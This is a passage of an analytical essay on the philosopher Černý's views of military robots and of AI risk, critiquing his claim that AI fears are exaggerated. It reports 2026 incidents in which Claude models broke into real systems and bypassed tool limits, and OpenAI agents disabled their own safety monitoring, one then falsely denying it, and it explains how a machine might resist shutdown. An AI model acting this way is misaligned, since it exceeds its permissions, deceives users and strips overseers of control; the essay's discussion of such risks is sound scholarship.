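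The last point is reasonable, but the distinction between risks and negative factors makes little difference here, because an argument from consequences has to count a possible harm according to its size and probability, whatever we call it. The benefits are also only possible, since Černý's claim that robots *should* be able to shoot more precisely than people is a prediction. The comparison with cars is too favourable to the robots, because few people try to fool a car, whereas an enemy on a battlefield has every reason to look for a robot's weaknesses and exploit them. A flaw in shared software could then affect every robot at once.

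His conditions may also lead to something close to a temporary ban, since a robot should stay out of use until its developers can show that it reliably distinguishes civilians from combatants. Arkin came to a similar view in 2014, when he preferred a moratorium to a ban.

Černý takes the danger of an arms race more seriously. States might compete to build more or better robots, which would increase tension between them. Governments might also go to war more readily, since voters have less reason to object when they do not expect their own soldiers to die. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, makes a related point about weapons that put their operators at no risk. Černý concedes that if wars became less deadly but more frequent, the total number of deaths could stay the same or increase. He accepts that such effects could outweigh all the benefits.

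He answers that these fears will not stop anyone. He writes that Russia is openly developing such robots and that, with so much distrust between states, it would be unwise for others to stop. This may be a good reason for one country not to disarm alone, but it doesn't show that the robots do more good than harm, which is the question the paper was meant to discuss. If every state builds them only because the others do, every state may end up worse off, and the usual remedy is a treaty.

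The international talks give some support to Černý's doubts about a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not agreed on one by the start of that year. Some see little need for new rules. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a Pentagon directive already supplies the kind of "limitations and constraints" that the UN General Assembly has called for. States did ban blinding laser weapons under the same convention in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. But those lasers mattered much less to military planners than autonomy does, and inspectors would find it hard to check whether a robot's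 software can fire without permission. A complete ban looks unlikely. Limits on where robots may operate and whom they may target are a more modest goal, and Černý's account of autonomy would help to draft them.

### Dignity and responsibility

Černý says that his paper deals mainly with consequences. This is surprising because he is a deontologist, and the obvious question for a deontologist is whether letting a machine decide to kill someone is wrong regardless of the consequences.

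Many critics object that even an enemy soldier is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it means to take a life, and that a robot treats him as an object to be cleared away. *Robots and Respect* concludes that the foundations of this objection are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. One difficulty is that landmines and homing missiles don't understand death either. Critics can reply that mines are wrong for the same reason, or that a person has at least chosen the missile's target. Černý could also argue that a civilian spared by a robot has more reason to care about being alive than about who made the decision. But it would be strange for him to appeal to the outcome here when he refuses to push one man off a bridge to save five.

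He says a full treatment of the ethics of military robots would take a monograph. The Young Academy of Europe says he works on just war theory but lists no book by him on the subject.

Responsibility is the other large omission. Critics speak of "responsibility gaps", according to *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Weapons, Ethics, and Law* (2024), an announcement by the Institute of Philosophy, Czech Academy of Sciences, of a lecture by Nathan Wood. Suppose a robot mistakes a family for a group of fighters and kills them. The commander did not choose the target, the programmer did not foresee the situation, and nobody can punish the robot. CETE-P, the Prague centre that succeeded the Karel Čapek Centre, devoted an episode of its podcast *Zelený drát* (Green Wire) to Černý's views on military AI, including who is responsible when it makes a mistake. The question was also on the programme for Colours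 of Ostrava's *AI at War* (2026), a festival discussion on 17 July 2026 with Černý and the image-processing researcher Barbara Zitová. The announcements of the episode and the discussion do not give his answer.

Černý's earlier work suggests part of an answer to who should be responsible for harm done by military robots. The commission he chaired wanted developers and managers of driverless cars to accept responsibility in advance, and it was satisfied with a Czech rule that makes a vehicle's operator pay for damage regardless of fault. A state could likewise agree to compensate the victims of its robots. Criminal guilt is harder to assign because it usually depends on what a person intended or knew. Harašta, Kasl and Vostoupal (2026), in *Challenges of autonomous weapon systems for international criminal law*, find Czech law generally flexible enough to apply to new technologies, but they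 call for more precise rules to ensure accountability and describe the domestic debate as limited. Černý's account of intention could contribute to that debate. If a commander sends a robot into a crowded town knowing that it often confuses civilians with fighters, and would send it again after the first mistake, we can infer a good deal from his conduct about what he was willing to do, even if he never chose a target.

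## Public arguments about the dangers of AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, and within weeks an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on more powerful systems for six months. Černý responded to the alarm that year in two texts, which both conclude that the fear is exaggerated and that human passivity is the bigger problem. CEVAST's *Máme se BÁT umělé inteligence?* (Should We Be Afraid of AI?) is an illustrated booklet that he wrote with ten others, including Wiedermann, Hříbek, Novotný, specialists in neural networks and two lawyers. *Opravdu se máme bát umělé inteligence?* (Should We Really Be Afraid of AI?), which he wrote with Wiedermann for a collection for people who train physics teachers, makes much the same case with more footnotes and some jokes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

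### What the pessimists fear

In both texts, a risk is a possibility that something bad will happen, and it has a scope, a severity and a probability. Scope can be personal, local, global or transgenerational, and severity can be mild, bearable or terminal. For example, a fatal fall is personal and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and usually bearable. An existential risk, which is at the top of both scales, is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse that would permanently end civilisation as we know it and leave any survivors without science, culture or respect for human rights.

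This definition does not include probability. So when Černý and his co-authors say that AI in its present form is not an existential risk, they must mean that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since nobody disputes how bad it would be. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 10.

The booklet attributes the following argument to the pessimists, above all to Nick Bostrom:

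1. One day people will create general AI.
2. They will then give it the task of improving itself.
3. Superintelligence will probably follow soon afterwards.
4. The superintelligence will go on improving itself.
5. The result will be an explosion of ever more intelligent machines, far beyond human understanding and control.

Losing control of a machine doesn't by itself mean that it would hurt people, so the pessimists also have to explain why it would. They don't think it has to be hostile. People who build a dam have nothing against the ants whose nest they flood. A machine told to make everyone happy might drug us all, and one told to stop climate change might get rid of the polluters.

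Step 2 doesn't even require people to set the task. In a footnote, Černý and Wiedermann explain Bostrom's idea of instrumental goals, which are goals that help to achieve a final goal. If the final goal is to find a cure for cancer, a cleverer machine would be more likely to succeed, so the machine might secretly adopt the instrumental goal of improving itself. The booklet makes a similar point about the off switch. A machine doesn't need an instinct of self-preservation to resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

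### The Chinese room

Černý and his co-authors reply that today's systems don't understand anything. They rely on a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a detailed manual. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the sequences of characters and passes back the reply that the manual prescribes. From outside he seems to speak Chinese, but he only manipulates symbols. In the booklet, they describe GPT-4 as a huge Chinese room that compiled its own manual by learning statistical relations between words, sentences and contexts, and they add that it has no intentions and can't want anything.

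Philosophers have disputed Searle's conclusion for decades, often by arguing that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. The pessimists can accept his conclusion, however, because a machine could get out of control without understanding the symbols it processes. If someone connected the room to a bank's payment system, the right string of characters would move money whether or not anyone inside could read it. Searle's target was strong AI, which has human properties such as self-awareness, and the booklet notes that neither general AI nor superintelligence has to be strong.

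Černý and Wiedermann concluded that a network like GPT-4 could not suddenly decide to attack bank accounts in secret and finance an army of machines, or create better versions of itself and hide them in cyberspace. This was a fairly safe claim about a chatbot, but by 2026 companies were running language models as agents, which can browse websites, change software and execute commands.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during a test of hacking skills. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. This mix-up may not fully explain the break-ins, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation,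 one model still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic also found that the models never departed from the exercise or tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic reported milder behaviour in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

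Two cases at OpenAI are closer to what Černý and Wiedermann ruled out, because the agents weakened the systems monitoring them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its monitoring while moving a program and then told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

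No agent in these reports steals money for itself or hides copies of itself, so the reports don't refute the literal prediction, but they do undermine the reasoning behind it. Černý and Wiedermann argued that a network would not do such things because it has no desires, and the booklet says that such networks can do only what people built and trained them to do. Yet these agents broke into systems, disabled safeguards and gave a false report without anyone asking them to.

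It is still unclear whether the agents understood what they were doing. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and an agent that had lost track of its own changes might have produced the same denial. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no "satisfying explanation". It is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. Searle could accept all of these reports without giving up his argument, but even if he were right, the security team would still have lost its alerts.

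### How far away is general AI?

Both texts accept that general AI may come one day but say it was nowhere near in 2023. Černý and Wiedermann compare worrying about a superintelligence's attitude to people with worrying that a colony on Mars will want independence. The tone is calmer than in Černý's interview with Patrick Lin.

The booklet classifies every existing system as narrow AI, which can solve only a narrowly defined group of problems, such as chess or pattern recognition. But it also describes GPT-4 holding conversations, translating Latin and ancient Greek, summarising texts, doing mathematics and writing programs, so the label "narrow" is not very informative.

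In another footnote, Černý and Wiedermann observe that the dispute about how close we are to general AI is partly philosophical, because experts disagree about what general intelligence is. I think this is right, but it also counts against their own confidence that general AI is far off. They accuse the pessimists of treating the unknown as if it were known, but if nobody knows how to reach general AI, Černý and Wiedermann can't know that it will take a long time.

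The booklet also suggests, more tentatively, that instead of a single all-round machine there might be systems with no intelligence in some areas, human intelligence in others and superhuman intelligence in others. This suggestion has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. But an uneven system isn't necessarily safe. One that is superhuman at finding security holes but has no practical wisdom may be more dangerous than one that is mediocre at everything.

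### Would a superintelligence be so stupid?

In one witty reply, Černý and Wiedermann argue that the story of evil AI is really about *stupid* AI. In that story, a superintelligent, well-read machine fails to realise that drugging everyone is a bad idea, or turns the whole planet into paperclips without noticing how silly this is. They refer readers to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is similarly sceptical.

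The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A clever tax adviser may know what parliament meant by a law and still use the loophole, because the client pays for a lower bill. The paperclip machine might likewise know that people would hate what it is doing. If its goal is to make paperclips, knowing this gives it no reason to stop, but helps it predict who will try to interfere. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of setting the right goal with King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for and then could not eat.

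The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon offer a better version of the "stupid AI" reply. They argue that the pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving goals one already has.

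This is a problem for anyone who moves between the two senses without noticing. But a machine could think about its goal and still keep it, just as a fraudster can understand a lecture on ethics and still commit fraud. To show that intelligence would make a machine safe, we would also have to show that whoever understands what is right will be moved to do it. Some philosophers believe this, but Černý and Wiedermann don't argue for it.

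Stupidity in an AI isn't reassuring. The OpenAI agent that silenced the security alerts had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it took this as a reason to stop the alerts too. Most people would call that stupid, but the agent was still clever enough to silence the alerts.

### The problems of the present

Černý and his co-authors also worry that talk of superintelligence distracts people from existing problems. They describe several:

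- **Opaque decisions.** A neural network adjusts itself so many times during training that even its developers can't follow how it reaches a result. Someone who is refused a mortgage may then have no way to understand the decision or appeal against it.
- **Bias.** If minorities are missing from the training data, a driverless car may recognise them less reliably and put them at greater risk. The booklet also calls an American program for predicting reoffending unfair to African Americans.
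- **Work.** Automation threatens many jobs. Černý and his co-authors insist that it is people who replace other people with machines, and that a society could share out the profits, for instance through an unconditional basic income.
- **Bad thinking.** People check sources poorly and shut themselves in information bubbles. Algorithms make this worse, though they didn't start it.

Černý and Wiedermann take the phrase "pandemic of bad thinking" from the philosophers Steven Nadler and Lawrence Shapiro, and compare critical thinking to an immune system. Černý also used the phrase in the title of a talk for *Racionální přístupy ke COVID-19 napříč disciplínami*, a conference on rational approaches to COVID-19.

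These problems are serious, but they are evidence of distraction only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues looked for such an effect and found little sign of it. US President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs while the debate about extinction was at its height. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady or growing public interest in AI ethics.

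Their evidence is patchy, coming mostly from America in 2023 and 2024 and partly from a blog post. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause. They also concede that there can be trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. Still, anyone who says that one debate crowds out the other should be able to show it happening. The two Czech texts offer no evidence of it, and the booklet itself covers both subjects in eighteen pages.

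### Algorithmic literacy and human responsibility

Both texts propose *algorithmic literacy* as the remedy, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to use AI sensibly, critically and morally. Sensible use requires knowing what a tool is for, and critical use requires knowing its limits. A critical user does not trust a chatbot's medical advice as readily as its spelling corrections, for example. Moral use means respecting human dignity and rights and distributing risks and benefits fairly, and developers must also build this respect into their systems. Černý and Wiedermann want schools at every level to teach it.

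This would help with bad thinking, but it would do much less for a person refused a mortgage by a bank's program, who may be highly literate and still never see how the program works. That person needs a legal right to an explanation. The booklet discusses law, including the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, but its call to action is mostly about attitudes.

Černý and his co-authors base the remedy on the claim that humans are at fault if a chatbot trained on human conversations turns racist, and they say the same about lost jobs and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, which we have good reason to correct anyway, so we have little need to study the possibility of machines taking over.

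They answer that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help us decide what to do. When a bridge collapses, we can blame the engineers, but other engineers still have to find out why it fell. Similarly, people may be responsible for everything an AI agent does and still need to know why it removed its monitor. Working out which human failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios.

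Kapoor and colleagues show how someone could keep Černý's emphasis on society while taking advanced AI more seriously. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they regard designing AI to have the right aims as only one of several defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two of them had already objected to treating AI like a separate species. The Czech booklet similarly rejects the picture of "us" against the machines and expresses the hope that humans and machines can develop together.

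They treat step 2 of the pessimists' argument differently. Černý and his co-authors called thinking about the risks of general AI premature. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. Testing seems a better response to the uncertainty than deciding in advance how far away such AI is.

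### The slides of 2024 and his public role

Černý returned to the subject in *Existenční rizika* (Existential Risks), a set of twenty slides. They come from a conference on scientific integrity that the Academy held in Prague on 24–26 September 2024, according to the Academy's *Etika ve vědě a ve společnosti* (2024). Most of the headings cover pessimists' ideas, including the orthogonality thesis, instrumental goals, "perverse" fulfilment of a goal and the path to extinction. One slide lists abilities that could help a machine take power, such as hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation.

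Another slide recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the use of atomic energy as complete nonsense on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk the next day. Pessimists like this story because it warns against experts who are sure that something is far off, as Černý and Wiedermann had been the year before. But Černý may have included it only to explain the pessimists' case. A late slide is titled "Terra incognita", which fits his older complaint that pessimists claim to know too much. The slide headings alone are not enough to conclude that he changed his mind.

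He does not seem to have published anything on existential risk in 2025 or 2026. His festival discussion in July 2026 was about military AI and came before the reports on agents, so his view of them is unknown.

Černý has meanwhile kept teaching medical ethics. His listed courses at Masaryk University from 2022 to spring 2025 include ethics for dentists, nutritional therapists and intensive care staff. In autumn 2022 the Faculty of Medicine also offered his "Roboethics: from RUR to artificial intelligence", and by 2025 he was teaching at the faculties of arts and informatics. He regularly appears on Czech Television and Czech Radio, gives public lectures and writes for newspapers and magazines. In 2025 the Czech Academy of Sciences awarded him its medal for popularising science.
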